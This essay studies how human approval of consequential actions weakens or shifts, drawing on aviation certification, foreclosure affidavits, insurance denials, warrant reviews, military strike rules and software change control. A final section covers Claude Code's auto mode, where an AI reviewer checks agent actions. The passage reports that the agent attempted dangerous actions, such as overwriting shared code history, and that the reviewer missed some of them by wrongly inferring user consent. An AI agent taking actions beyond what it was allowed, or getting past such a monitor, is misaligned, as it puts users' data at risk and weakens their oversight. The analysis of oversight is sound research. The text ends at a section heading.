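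Some of the fixes took much longer. The inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the FAA agreed with all of them, but the inspector general's website still lists two as open. One is that the FAA update its rule on modified aircraft to cover new technology added to an old design, as MCAS was.

Boeing has meanwhile regained authority over the final check on each 737 MAX and 787. The FAA (2025) renewed the company's authorization for three years from June 2025, and from 29 September 2025 it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for some of these aircraft. Boeing and the agency issued them in alternate weeks. The FAA (2026) concluded from eight months of data that both had made comparable findings about production quality, and on 20 July 2026 it returned to Boeing the authority to issue certificates for all aircraft of both types.

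This delegation was much more careful than most. The FAA set conditions first, returned the power in stages, and compared the new approver with the old one on the same production lines. It said the change would let its inspectors do more good by looking for defects earlier in production.

If Boeing and the FAA find similar numbers of defects, that is reassuring about common defects but is little evidence about rare ones. Suppose one aircraft in 200 has a serious hidden defect, and Boeing and the FAA each check 200 aircraft. The FAA catches every such defect and Boeing catches only half. The FAA would find one on average and Boeing half of one, but more than half the time Boeing would find at least as many as the FAA. Planting defects on purpose would show more clearly how many each one misses, provided someone removed them all before delivery.

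Workload may also have played a part. After a panel blew off a MAX in flight in January 2024, the FAA capped Boeing's production of the type. In the year before it fully restored Boeing's authority to certify its own jets, the agency raised the cap from 38 to 47 aircraft a month, according to Funk (2026) in *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*. At the cap, the same inspectors would have had to issue 24% more certificates a month. The FAA cited quality data and better use of inspectors' time as its reasons for restoring the authority. Both could be sound, but a growing queue would have pushed the agency towards the same decision.

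The agency has kept more control over design. In August 2026, after almost a decade of review, it certified the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft. The FAA (2026) said it had carried out or directly reviewed significant work on the flight controls, the safety assessments and other novel or safety-critical areas. This division makes sense because a design mistake goes into every aircraft built, whereas one made on the production line may affect a single aircraft or a batch.

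## Why do approvers keep signing but stop checking?

When the FAA delegated work on the 737 MAX, Boeing's employees became the approvers. Approval can also weaken while the same people keep signing. Outsiders learn of this only if somebody testifies, leaks the records or measures how long each decision took.

### Ten thousand signatures a month

In 23 American states and jurisdictions, a lender had to go to court to foreclose on a home. An employee of the lender usually swore in an affidavit that the lender held the mortgage and that the borrower had fallen behind on payments. Judges routinely decided these cases from the documents, without a trial, so the employee's check could be the last one before the borrower lost the home.

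Jeffrey Stephan signed such affidavits for GMAC Mortgage. In Maine District Court's *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), he estimated that he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day. He agreed that he might have been signing 10,000 a month the previous December. At 400 a day, an eight-hour shift without breaks leaves 72 seconds for each document.

Outside lawyers drafted the affidavits and filled in the amounts owed. Stephan's team of 14 printed them and stamped his name on them, but did not check the figures. Stephan testified that he compared the affidavits with the company's computer system before signing. However, *Ally Financial, Incorporated Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), a report by the US housing department's Office of Inspector General, concludes from two of his depositions that he routinely signed without reviewing the supporting documents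 or verifying the information. Even by his own account, he could confirm only that an affidavit matched the system. He did not know how payments were entered or how the company kept the data accurate.

Because the work was split among so many people, each could assume that somebody else had checked it. Beth Ann Cottrell, who signed documents for JPMorgan Chase, testified that she lacked personal knowledge of them but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge", according to the news organisation ProPublica.

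HUD Office of Inspector General's *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012) reports robo-signing, the practice of signing documents without properly checking them, at all five of the largest companies servicing government-insured mortgages. Most signers at Wells Fargo checked only that their own names were typed correctly. Wells Fargo and Chase also gave employees titles such as vice president solely to let them sign, which kept the rank on the forms high.

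It is less clear how many of the affidavits were wrong. Ally told HousingWire that its internal review had found no misstatements about loan balances, missed payments or who owned the loans. The watchdog, however, found unsupported or miscalculated debts at Bank of America and Chase. In February 2012 the government announced a $25 billion settlement with the five companies. The banks' own controls had not exposed Stephan's practice. Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer representing a Maine homeowner for free, helped uncover it after noticing the same signature on several documents, according to the ABA Journal.

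### Rejecting a claim in 1.2 seconds

Many US states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, had rejected over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes a claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, enough work for more than 70 full-time doctors over the two months.

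Cigna's PXDX system checks the diagnosis on each claim against a list of diagnoses for which the company will pay for that test or treatment. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the software marks the claim for rejection. Former employees said company doctors then signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. One former Cigna doctor said that fifty claims took "all of 10 seconds".

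Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that PXDX let doctors reject claims without examining them, but declined to give details. The company said it created the system to pay for routine screenings faster, and that nobody was refused care because the reviews took place after treatment. The figures come from an internal spreadsheet, which former Cigna doctors said counted only rejections. It is unclear how many claims PXDX approves.

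Cigna's doctors had not necessarily read these claims more carefully before. A full review could cost a few hundred dollars, so the company had found it cheaper to pay many small claims. In 2014 it was paying for every test of one type for nerve damage without looking at the file. Cigna estimated that adding the test to the PXDX list would produce more than 17,800 rejections a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per rejection, too little to pay for a full review of each one, so the saving depended on doctors signing without reading the claims.

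Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive who led the team that created the list, said that it only identified claims the company had a right to reject. If so, a fast rejection could be correct whenever the diagnosis alone is enough to decide the claim. But Nick van Terheyden, a physician, needed a $350 blood test to find out whether he was short of vitamin D. Cigna rejected the claim even though the test confirmed the deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the decision because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside doctor read the file and overruled both Cigna doctors.

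Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX rejection. At that rate, if doctors wrongly rejected 10,000 claims, about 9,500 of those rejections would go unchallenged. A doctor who saw few successful appeals might take that as evidence that the list was accurate.

### Three minutes for a search warrant

American police often need a judge's approval before they search a home or a phone. The judge has to find probable cause, a reasonable basis for believing the search will turn up evidence of a crime. *Unwarranted Warrants?* (de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) studied 33,465 electronic warrant applications in Utah from March 2017 to January 2020. The state's computer system recorded when the judge opened and decided each application.

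| Decision | Median time | Fastest tenth took at most |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, drink-driving blood test | 1 min 58 s | 47 s |
| Approval, all other warrants | 3 min 11 s | 1 min 2 s |
| Denial | 6 min 54 s | 2 min 33 s |

Excluding applications the police withdrew, judges approved 93% at the first attempt and 98% eventually. Nobody knows how many applications should have failed, so the review times are more informative. If anything, they overstate how long judges spent reviewing, since they include time a judge spent on the phone with the application open.

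The median approved application contained 979 words. An average adult, reading nonfiction at 238 words a minute, would need just over four minutes to read it. Judges probably read legal documents faster than that, but de Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges skimmed at least half of the approved applications or left parts of them unread. Longer applications hardly took more time, with a correlation of 0.07 between length and review time (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). After accounting for differences between judges, districts and times of day, though, the researchers found that an extra 600 words added about a minute.

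Some of these quick approvals were probably correct. About half of a typical application is standard wording, the officer's qualifications and other material that a judge can safely skip. The median length of the factual part was 465 words, which an average reader can finish in two minutes. Drink-driving applications are nearly identical, and the driver's blood alcohol falls while the judge reads. Police investigating a group may also file several applications that differ only in the suspect's name.

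If judges are fast because the cases are easy, they should slow down for hard ones, and Utah's judges did to some extent. They spent more than twice as long on denials as on approvals, although some of that time went to writing the reason for the denial. Within the same district, however, some judges approved nearly everything while others approved less than 80%.

But some judges approved long, dangerous requests far too quickly to have read them. One application used almost 2,700 words to justify entering a home at night without knocking, and a judge approved it in 46 seconds, which would have meant reading about 3,500 words a minute. Another judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant that allowed police to seize a "rose gold iPhone with a clear case and broken screen protector". The warrant did not name the owner, so on its face it covered any phone of that description. The researchers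 read 231 approved applications chosen at random and found several with weak or overly broad grounds. They had expected most of the approvals to be justified, because police have little reason to submit applications that will fail.

A heavy workload doesn't fully explain the speed. In early 2020 judges received about 42 applications a day across Utah's eight districts, or just over five per district. Spending 15 minutes on each would take about 80 minutes a day. The judge on call also had to handle arrests, bail and protective orders, some of them late at night, and the busiest districts received far more than five applications. Even so, it seems unlikely that workload alone kept the statewide median review to three minutes.

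These reviews may not have become shorter. A study published in 1985, long before electronic applications, observed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median length of two minutes and 12 seconds. But applying may now take less effort. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that having to see a judge in person used to discourage officers from making weak requests, and that electronic systems removed this obstacle. Utah's daily applications rose by more than half between 2017 and early 2020, although new laws requiring warrants for digital records probably contributed. If the argument is right, a judge who reviews as carefully as ever will still approve more bad warrants, because more of the applications are bad.

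The judges seem not to have known how fast their reviews were. Those who heard the results were shocked that a review could take less than a minute.

### What happens when problems are rare?

Laboratory experiments, like seeded tests, can measure carefulness directly. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) tested how often volunteers missed tools in cluttered images resembling airport X-rays. When half of the images contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did. This increase in misses as targets become rarer is the rare-target effect. Someone who keeps finding nothing learns to stop searching sooner, which saves time and is usually the right decision.

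Fleck and Mitroff (2007) questioned this explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. When they let people correct their previous answer, the effect largely disappeared. Many of the misses in their experiment were slips of the finger by people who had got used to pressing "no". Wolfe's group then repeated the test with more realistic luggage images, and people still missed many rare targets even though they could correct themselves. An "undo" button may therefore help an approver who clicks too quickly, but not one who never noticed the problem.

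Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, to the ordinary work of a breast screening clinic over several months. Cancer was still rare among all the images, and the radiologists missed 30% of the added cases. When some of them read the same 100 images as a separate set, they missed 12%.

At a miss rate of 30%, approvers would let through three of every ten bad requests despite looking at each one. The size of the effect may not carry over from tumour searches to warrants, because a judge has to weigh an argument as well as spot an object.

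Repetition also weakens people's response to warnings, a process called habituation. Vance and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, tracked people's eye movements and brain activity as they saw the same computer warnings on five consecutive days. Attention fell during each day and only partly recovered overnight. In a separate three-week trial, people installing phone apps heeded warnings about risky permissions less and less. Changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline.

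People don't ignore every warning, though. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million security warnings in Firefox and Chrome. Users clicked past about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malicious and fraudulent websites and a quarter of Chrome's. But they clicked past 70% of Chrome's warnings about faulty security certificates, which often appear on harmless sites. Habituation therefore seems to depend on what people have learned about a particular warning as well as on how many warnings they see.

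### Deferring to the machine

At Cigna, the doctor saw a recommendation that software had already made. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews decades of research on such situations. In a typical experiment, volunteers in a simple flight simulator steer and manage fuel by hand while an automatic system monitors the engine gauges. Occasionally the system fails to report a fault. Volunteers catch most of these failures when they only have the gauges to watch, but miss many more when they also have to steer. Parasuraman and Manzey found that both experts and beginners make these mistakes, and that neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent them.

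A more recent experiment gave 27 radiologists a computer's assessment of each mammogram, which was sometimes deliberately wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) reports that the least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the computer was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced did better, at 82% and 46%, but they still rated more than half of the mammograms incorrectly when the computer was wrong.

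Automation bias may be partly a habit of deferring to any adviser. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked people in the Netherlands to make a decision about a public employee, with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. People followed the algorithm no more often than the human. On that evidence, a busy approver might defer to a junior colleague as much as to software. Cottrell relied on her staff much as Cigna's doctors relied on PXDX.

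### Three causes with different remedies

Approvers may stop checking because they are tired, because they have learned to expect harmless requests, or because the job doesn't give them enough information or time to judge. All three causes produce quick signatures and high approval rates. A tester can distinguish between the causes by planting bad requests and varying when they arrive, how common they are, and what the approver sees.

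| Cause | Result in seeded cases | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue within a session | The approver catches fewer bad cases as the session goes on, and more again after a break | Shorter sessions and fewer requests |
| Learned expectation | The approver misses bad cases even when rested, but catches more once they become common | Meeting bad cases more often, and hearing about the ones missed |
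| Missing information or time | The approver misses bad cases even when rested and expecting them, but catches more when given the full file and time to read it | Better files and more time for each request |

Suppose the director of the chemical plant signs forty switch-off forms on a Friday afternoon. If she catches bad requests among the first ten forms but not the last ten, she should sign in smaller batches. If she misses them from the start because the engineers have never been wrong before, smaller batches won't help much. If the form doesn't mention that a crew will be welding next door, she can't catch the danger, however alert and suspicious she is.

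Fatigue is easier to claim than to prove. In a 2011 study of Israeli parole hearings, Danziger and colleagues found that favourable rulings fell from about 65% to nearly zero between breaks. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard replied that prisoners without lawyers, who tend to do worse, usually came last before a break. Anyone testing approvers for fatigue should therefore put seeded cases in random positions. Fatigue also doesn't always lead to approval. If the parole judges were tired, they defaulted to refusing, which left the prisoner's situation unchanged.

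Missing information seems to best explain what happened at Cigna and GMAC. If the former employees are right, Cigna's doctors never opened the files, so a rested doctor would have signed the same rejections. Stephan had about a minute for each affidavit and no way to confirm that the computer was right. Managers at both companies had arranged the work so that nobody could do the check their signature implied.

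Learned expectation fits Utah's judges better than a lack of information or time, because they had the full application on the screen and most could probably have found more time to read it. They saw application after application that deserved approval, and they rarely heard about their mistakes because courts seldom overturn a warrant. Judges spent about 13 seconds less on an application for each additional year on the bench. That could mean that experienced judges had come to expect nothing wrong, or that they had learned where to look. Telling these apart would require giving new and veteran judges the same flawed applications and comparing how many each group refused.

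## Does authority ever move back up, and is moving it down always a loss?

In most of the cases so far, approval authority ended at a lower level than it started, but that may partly reflect which cases people choose to study. The American rules for killing terrorism suspects outside war zones are a fairer test. Presidents have rewritten them several times since 2013, and redacted texts of three versions are now public.

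### Who could approve a strike outside a war zone?

The rules cover drone strikes and raids in countries such as Yemen and Somalia. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* describes a leaked study of how approval worked there in 2011 and 2012. Seven decision makers, including the president, all had to approve a strike. Planners also had to expect that civilian casualties would be minimal.

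President Obama set out a formal procedure in the White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (May 2013). The president approved each agency's overall plan. Within a plan, the agency's head could approve killing a named person if the heads of the other departments involved all agreed. The agency head had to inform the president first and could not delegate the decision. If the department heads disagreed, or if the target was American, the president decided. A strike also required "near certainty" that it would not injure or kill any non-combatant.

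This tightened the standard for civilian harm, because near certainty of no casualties is stricter than an expectation of few. But if the leaked study is right, the president no longer had to personally approve uncontested targets, so the rank required for approval fell slightly.

President Trump moved more decisions down with *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017). Agencies proposed "operating principles", which could cover a whole campaign. Each proposal had to state the expected tempo of operations and how far down strike approval would go. The president had to approve any proposal against a new group, and in some other cases that remain classified. A committee of deputy department heads could decide the rest. The near-certainty standard for civilians stayed, but agencies could propose exceptions. They had to report within 14 days after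 an operation or campaign, rather than within 48 hours after each strike, as the 2013 rules had required.

The operating principles were in effect a blanket approval. They may also have formalized an existing practice, because agencies were already working under "varied delegations of authority", according to a footnote.

President Biden's staff suspended this arrangement on his first day in office, in January 2021, and required White House permission for such strikes while they reviewed the rules, The New York Times reported that March. In November 2022, the White House's *Notification of a Change to the Legal and Policy Frameworks* told Congress that Biden had approved a permanent replacement. Under this replacement, the *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, the president approved a plan for each country and the name of each person whom agencies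 could target. Approval of a name lasted until the next annual review. The president also decided on exceptions, but could grant some in advance as part of a country plan.

In February 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that gave commanders in Africa more freedom to choose targets. CBS News reported that it was unclear whether other regional commands had received the same directive. A defense official told the reporter Riley Ceder that senior officers could now strike without White House approval if the target already had an official terrorist designation. Trump had signed an order in January that applied this designation to drug cartels. Officials also designate groups for other purposes, such as freezing their money, and doing so may also widen the range of people officers can attack.

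| Rules | Who approved the overall plan | Who approved killing a named person |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The president | The agency head if all departments agreed, otherwise the president |
| 2017 | The president for a new group and in some classified cases, otherwise deputy department heads | Whatever level the plan set |
| 2021 (interim) | Not public | The White House |
| 2022 | The president | The president |
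| 2025 | Not public | Senior commanders, for groups already designated |

The 2013 rules lasted about four and a half years, the 2017 rules just over three, and Biden's about four. Each reversal followed a change of president, and none needed an accident to prompt it, which fits the ratchet argument poorly. The 2013 rules did respond to outside pressure, though, as the American Society of International Law traces them to calls for greater transparency.

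Workload doesn't explain the timing well either. Officials did complain in 2025 that White House involvement made them too slow to hit targets that could disappear. But Lamothe reports in *Pentagon relaxes rules on airstrikes, raids, officials say* that a significant spike in strikes followed Trump's loosening of battlefield restrictions in his first term. Frequent strikes can therefore result from delegation as well as cause it. They should also make authority harder to take back, because the president would have more strikes to consider, yet Biden took it back on his first day.

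### Strikes that the rules don't reach

Even the strictest of these rules, the 2013 procedure, applied to only some American strikes. It did not cover "areas of active hostilities", which in July 2016 included Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan, according to ASIL. Commanders gained authority over risky strikes in Iraq and Syria from 2015, while the 2013 rules remained in force elsewhere.

Under the 2022 rules, the president decided which countries counted as areas of active hostilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States carries out 100 strikes a year, 40 of them under rules that require the president's approval. If the president then reclassifies a whole country, where 30 of those 40 take place, as an area of active hostilities, the share needing presidential approval falls from 40% to 10%, although the text of the rules hasn't changed.

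Self-defence was another exception in both the 2017 and 2022 rules. US Africa Command says on its website that it uses defensive strikes when American or partner forces are in imminent danger. CBS News reports that the regional command usually authorises these strikes itself. Even when the formal rules were tightest, commanders could therefore still approve strikes as self-defence, the route that the strike cell Talon Anvil reportedly used in Syria.

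### A commander restricts air strikes in Afghanistan

General Stanley McChrystal took command of coalition forces in Afghanistan in June 2009, a month after American air strikes in Farah province had killed dozens of civilians. In July he issued a tactical directive telling leaders at every level to limit air strikes on homes. The public version omits the conditions under which they could still order one. McChrystal believed the coalition could lose the war by killing civilians, since each death turned more Afghans against it. A scandal, a new commander and a new strategy all came within a few weeks, so it is hard to say which caused the change.

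According to the United Nations mission in Afghanistan, civilian deaths from air strikes fell 69% in two years, from 552 in 2008 to 359 in 2009 and 171 in 2010, while the number of American troops roughly tripled. McChrystal's directive probably helped, but he issued it midway through 2009, and earlier commanders had issued similar ones. The extra troops may also have reduced the need for air strikes in some places. Total civilian deaths still rose because insurgents killed more people.

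The public text changed the standard for a strike more clearly than it changed the rank of the approver. When McChrystal's successor, General David Petraeus, revised the directive in August 2010, he told subordinate commanders not to add restrictions of their own without his approval, which suggests that some had been stricter than McChrystal required.

Restrictions can therefore accumulate on the way down a hierarchy. Suppose a general accepts strikes with up to ten expected casualties, and three headquarters below him each cut the limit they receive by a fifth. The unit at the bottom then has a limit of about five. Each headquarters has a reason to cut the limit if its superiors would blame it for dead civilians but not for a strike it refused. The ratchet argument works in reverse here, because after the Farah strikes everyone could see the harm from a bad approval.

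Refusing a request for force can also kill people. In September 2009 insurgents ambushed American and Afghan troops at Ganjgal, in eastern Afghanistan. The troops asked for artillery and air support, but officers at a nearby base did not send it in time. Five Americans died as a result of the ambush. Jonathan Landay, a reporter who was with the troops, wrote that commanders had cited the new rules on civilian casualties when they refused artillery fire. Military investigators blamed negligent leadership at the base.

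### Ninety days of friction at Amazon

Amazon's shopping site had several outages in early March 2026. The one on 5 March reportedly led to 6.3 million lost orders, according to Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. The Financial Times then reported on an email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's technology. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) summarises the email as requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes.

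Amazon said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools were false. It said that only one of the outages involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In that case, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Roytburg (2026) adds in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that a document prepared for the company's review meeting originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents. According to the Financial Times, someone deleted the reference before the meeting.

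Internal Amazon documents described in the press set out a 90-day period of "controlled friction" for about 335 critical systems, during which engineers would need additional approvals and more documentation for important changes. That rule depends on which system an engineer changes, whether or not AI was involved, so Amazon could have imposed it and still be right that it has no special rule for AI-assisted work. The reported requirement for senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes remains disputed, but there is better evidence for temporarily stricter approval rules on critical systems.

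Outages prompted this tightening, as the ratchet argument predicts, but it had an end date from the start. Unless managers renew such a rule, approvals return to the old level after three months, whatever the reviewers have found. The 2022 strike rules put the deadline on the permission instead. An approved name had to pass a new review every year, so if nobody acts, the decision should return to the president.

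Eric Brandwine, a security vice president at Amazon, said in June 2026 that people who approve the actions of AI agents start out doing a good job, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports his remarks. Amazon said of the March outage that its systems had let one team's mistake have a broader effect than it should have, which suggests limiting how many customers a single change can affect. That limit would reduce the harm even when the approver misses the mistake.

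### The case for letting go

The best-known example of authority held too high is the American bombing of North Vietnam between 1965 and 1968. President Lyndon Johnson and a few advisers chose many of the targets at lunch on Tuesdays, and for most of the campaign no military officer regularly attended. Admiral Ulysses S. Grant Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, argued in his book *Strategy for Defeat* that this control from Washington wasted American air power.

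Johnson kept control of the bombing decisions because he feared that a bomb in the wrong place could bring China or the Soviet Union into the Vietnam War, as China had entered the Korean War in 1950. The historian Mark Clodfelter doubts that looser control would have won the war. In *The Limits of Air Power*, he argues that bombing the North could not have stopped the guerrillas in the South because they needed so few supplies from outside.

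Both sides can be partly right, because choosing a target involves several decisions. Bombing near the Chinese border risked a wider war, and a president can judge that risk better than a pilot or an admiral. The best time to attack a particular bridge depends on the weather and the anti-aircraft guns, which people close to the target know better. Aghion and Tirole's reasoning supports this division, since they expect organisations to centralise decisions that affect everyone else. Even Johnson's control had limits. Pilots on armed reconnaissance could attack trucks and trains they came across, and most American bombs fell outside North Vietnam.

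Military doctrine calls this kind of delegation mission command. A commander explains an operation's purpose and limits, and lets subordinates work out how to carry it out. The idea goes back to the 19th-century Prussian army, whose leaders concluded that orders from headquarters would often be out of date by the time they arrived. Current US Army doctrine expects subordinates to use initiative, but also requires competence, mutual trust and a shared understanding of the situation. Commanders are supposed to delegate as far as the situation allows, so they can still keep an especially dangerous decision for themselves.

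Supporters of the 2025 directive made a similar case for speed. Wes Bryant, the retired strike controller who defended the use of self-defence strikes in Syria, told Lamothe that approvals had been "caught at chokepoints". He thought holding up approvals made sense for operations with major geopolitical consequences but not for every strike. Bradley Bowman, a former Army officer at a Washington think tank, welcomed faster decisions because delay can lead to American deaths, but he warned against swinging "from one extreme to the other".

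Jason Dempsey, another former Army officer, objected that even precise strikes can create hostility towards the United States, and called the focus on killing terrorists shortsighted. His objection applies whoever approves the strike, but it also matters for delegation. A commander sees the target and the troops in danger, while resentment may build in another country over several years. If nobody makes the commander responsible for that slower harm, he or she will tend to leave it out of a faster decision.

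### What a survey of software teams can show

Software companies have better data on approvals than armies do, because they make far more changes and can count how many go wrong. Many require a senior manager or a change advisory board, a committee from outside the team, to approve changes before release. In *Accelerate*, Forsgren, Humble and Kim report from surveys that teams with external approval released less often, took longer to deliver changes and to recover from failures, and did not have a lower share of failed changes. They concluded that external approval was worse than having no approval process.

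A later survey by DORA, a research programme on software delivery, also found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failures (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019, *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report*). The programme's six years of research covered more than 31,000 professionals, but the number behind this finding may be much smaller. In a passage quoted by the software company Redgate, Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle add that extra approvals lead teams to release larger batches of changes less often, and that these batches are more likely to fail.

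The survey compares teams that chose their own procedures. If companies mostly require external approval for fragile or important systems, the approval could prevent many failures even if the averages show no benefit. In this invented example, external approval halves the failure rate for every kind of system, and each team makes the same number of changes.

| | Teams with approval | Their failure rate | Teams without approval | Their failure rate |
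|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile systems | 80 | 8% | 20 | 16% |
| Simple systems | 20 | 2% | 80 | 4% |
| All systems | 100 | 6.8% | 100 | 6.4% |

A researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that approval doesn't help. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, but a system's fragility is hard to measure by asking the people who work on it. Failures can also lead to stricter approval. A company may add approvals after a serious outage, as Amazon reportedly did, and a survey taken soon afterwards would show strict approval alongside frequent failures.

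Measuring failures per release can also make a review board look harmful even when it is catching faults. Suppose each change has a 2% chance of containing a serious fault. A team that releases changes one at a time will see 2% of its releases fail. Another team waits for a board that catches half of the faults, then releases 20 changes together. About 18% of its releases will fail, nine times the first team's rate, although only half as many faults reach customers. Large batches do make faults harder to find, because engineers have to search through 20 changes instead of one.

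A failure rate also gives a small display error the same weight as an outage that loses millions of orders. Approval of consequential actions exists mainly to prevent rare, severe failures, and an average over all changes shows little about them.

Despite these objections, the survey shows at least that external approval has no large benefit obvious enough to appear in the averages, and the queueing arithmetic alone makes it plausible that such approval slows changes down. The finding concerns approval from outside the team, so it doesn't support letting engineers approve their own work. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* notes that regulations commonly require someone other than the author to approve a change. A colleague on the same team can meet that requirement and will usually understand the code better than a committee does. To find out what a committee adds, a company could send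 the committee a random half of its changes, plant faults in a test copy of the software, and compare the number and severity of the faults that each kind of reviewer misses.

### A cycle, or a cycle that is slowly falling?

Approval authority sometimes moves back up. Under presidential rules, the authority to approve strikes moved down, up and down again within eight years, and the FAA took authority back from Boeing, then gradually returned it. But the limit on purchases that US federal employees can make without competing quotes roughly tripled between 2015 and 2025, after adjusting for inflation, with no sign of a reversal.

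Political attention may explain some of the difference. Presidents campaign on how the country fights terrorism, so a new president has a reason to reverse the previous one's rules, but few voters have an opinion about small federal purchases. If this is right, authority should move up and down where rivals for power disagree about who should hold it, and keep moving down where the only people paying attention are those who find the approval a nuisance.

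Authority can also drift downward over repeated cycles if each tightening stops a little short of the last. The strike rules show no sign of that so far. Under the 2022 rules the president approved every named target, whereas the 2013 rules usually left that to an agency head. Nobody outside the government can yet compare the two periods when the rules were loosest, because the 2025 directive isn't public.

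Two high points are too few to show a trend. If the rules rose and fell with no trend, the second high point would still be lower than the first about half the time. Three would come in descending order one time in six, and five one time in 120. The high points of 2013 and 2022 were nine years apart, so at that pace five would take 36 years to observe. Comparing many organisations would be quicker. A researcher could collect 20 years of signing limits from several hundred companies, adjust them for inflation, and check whether each company's limits after a tightening were stricter or looser than after the previous one.

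Even that would show only formal authority. A more useful record would count all American strikes each year, including those in war zones and those labelled self-defence, and give the rank of whoever approved each strike and how long they spent on it. If the share approved by the president kept falling through both the strict and the loose years, the decline would be real even though the written rules had moved authority back up.

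## What has happened to human approval of AI agents' actions?

The makers of AI agents can record every permission prompt and the answer to it, so they have better evidence on approval than most armies or companies do. Anthropic has published the most evidence, on its programming agent Claude Code. In less than five months of 2026, software replaced the user as the standard approver of Claude Code's actions.

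### From the user to an automated reviewer

When Anthropic launched auto mode in March, it acknowledged that users couldn't start a large task and walk away because they had to answer a prompt for every command and file change. Some users had already turned off all the prompts.

Anthropic published a description of auto mode on 25 March. The agent can read files, and edit those inside the project, without any check, because the user can inspect the edits later and restore an earlier version. A second AI model reviews shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), web requests and changes outside the project. It sees the user's messages and the proposed action but not the agent's own explanations, which might be persuasive and wrong. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, the user starts getting approval prompts again.

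Auto mode therefore has a machine approve shell commands, and it reclassifies edits inside the project, which used to need the user's approval, as needing no approval.

Anthropic tested the reviewer on 52 dangerous actions that Claude had attempted in employees' real sessions. Employees had refused some of them at the time, and the company had flagged others afterwards. The reviewer missed 17%, though with so few cases the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, in effect treating a general request as blanket approval. For example, a user who asks the agent to tidy up some proposed changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the shared history of the code.

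Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who skipped all prompts, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who approved each action carefully. It recommended the mode for the first group and for tasks where careful approval wasn't worth the trouble.

On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, 2026, *PSA*). Anthropic says the default now covers every plan, although sessions still start with manual approval in organisations that use its settings for American health-privacy law. This was an unusual rule change because the supplier made it but the user's files are at risk. Users can switch back to manual approval by pressing two keys, and an administrator can turn auto mode off for a whole organisation.

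On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps the following week, but the test results it published cover only Claude Code. A programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file, but nobody can recall an email that an agent has sent to the wrong person.

### What users did with the prompts

The case for the August change was based on users approving 97% of prompts, up from the 93% that Anthropic had reported in March. The rate could have risen because the agent behaved better rather than because users became less careful.

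Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented before starting a task, so they were willing to say no when they had a real choice. A rejected plan was not necessarily dangerous, since the user may just have wanted a different design. One option on the approval screen accepts the plan and also switches the session to auto mode, which ends the prompts.

Many users had also given blanket approvals. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Few of these users had kept to narrow rules. About 5% of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed any command that started a programming language such as Python, which is almost as broad because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Someone who is tired of approving one harmless test script can end up approving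 every script the agent later writes. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts turned off.

People who know the risks also give agents broad approval in advance. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) found in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI let its programming agent, Codex, run any command that began with "python". One user's standing rule allowed Codex to start another copy of Codex with no approvals at all.

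Auto mode removes some of this authority. While it is on, Claude Code ignores the broadest standing rules and sends the commands they would have allowed to the reviewer. The August change therefore added a check for users who had allowed every Python command, but it replaced human review with software for users who read each prompt carefully. People who had made skipping all checks their default kept that setting unless they accepted an offer to switch, so the change had the least effect on the people for whom Anthropic had mainly recommended auto mode in March. Anthropic responds that few of the people who still saw prompts were reading them carefully, and it ran an experiment to test this.

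### One dangerous command among the safe ones

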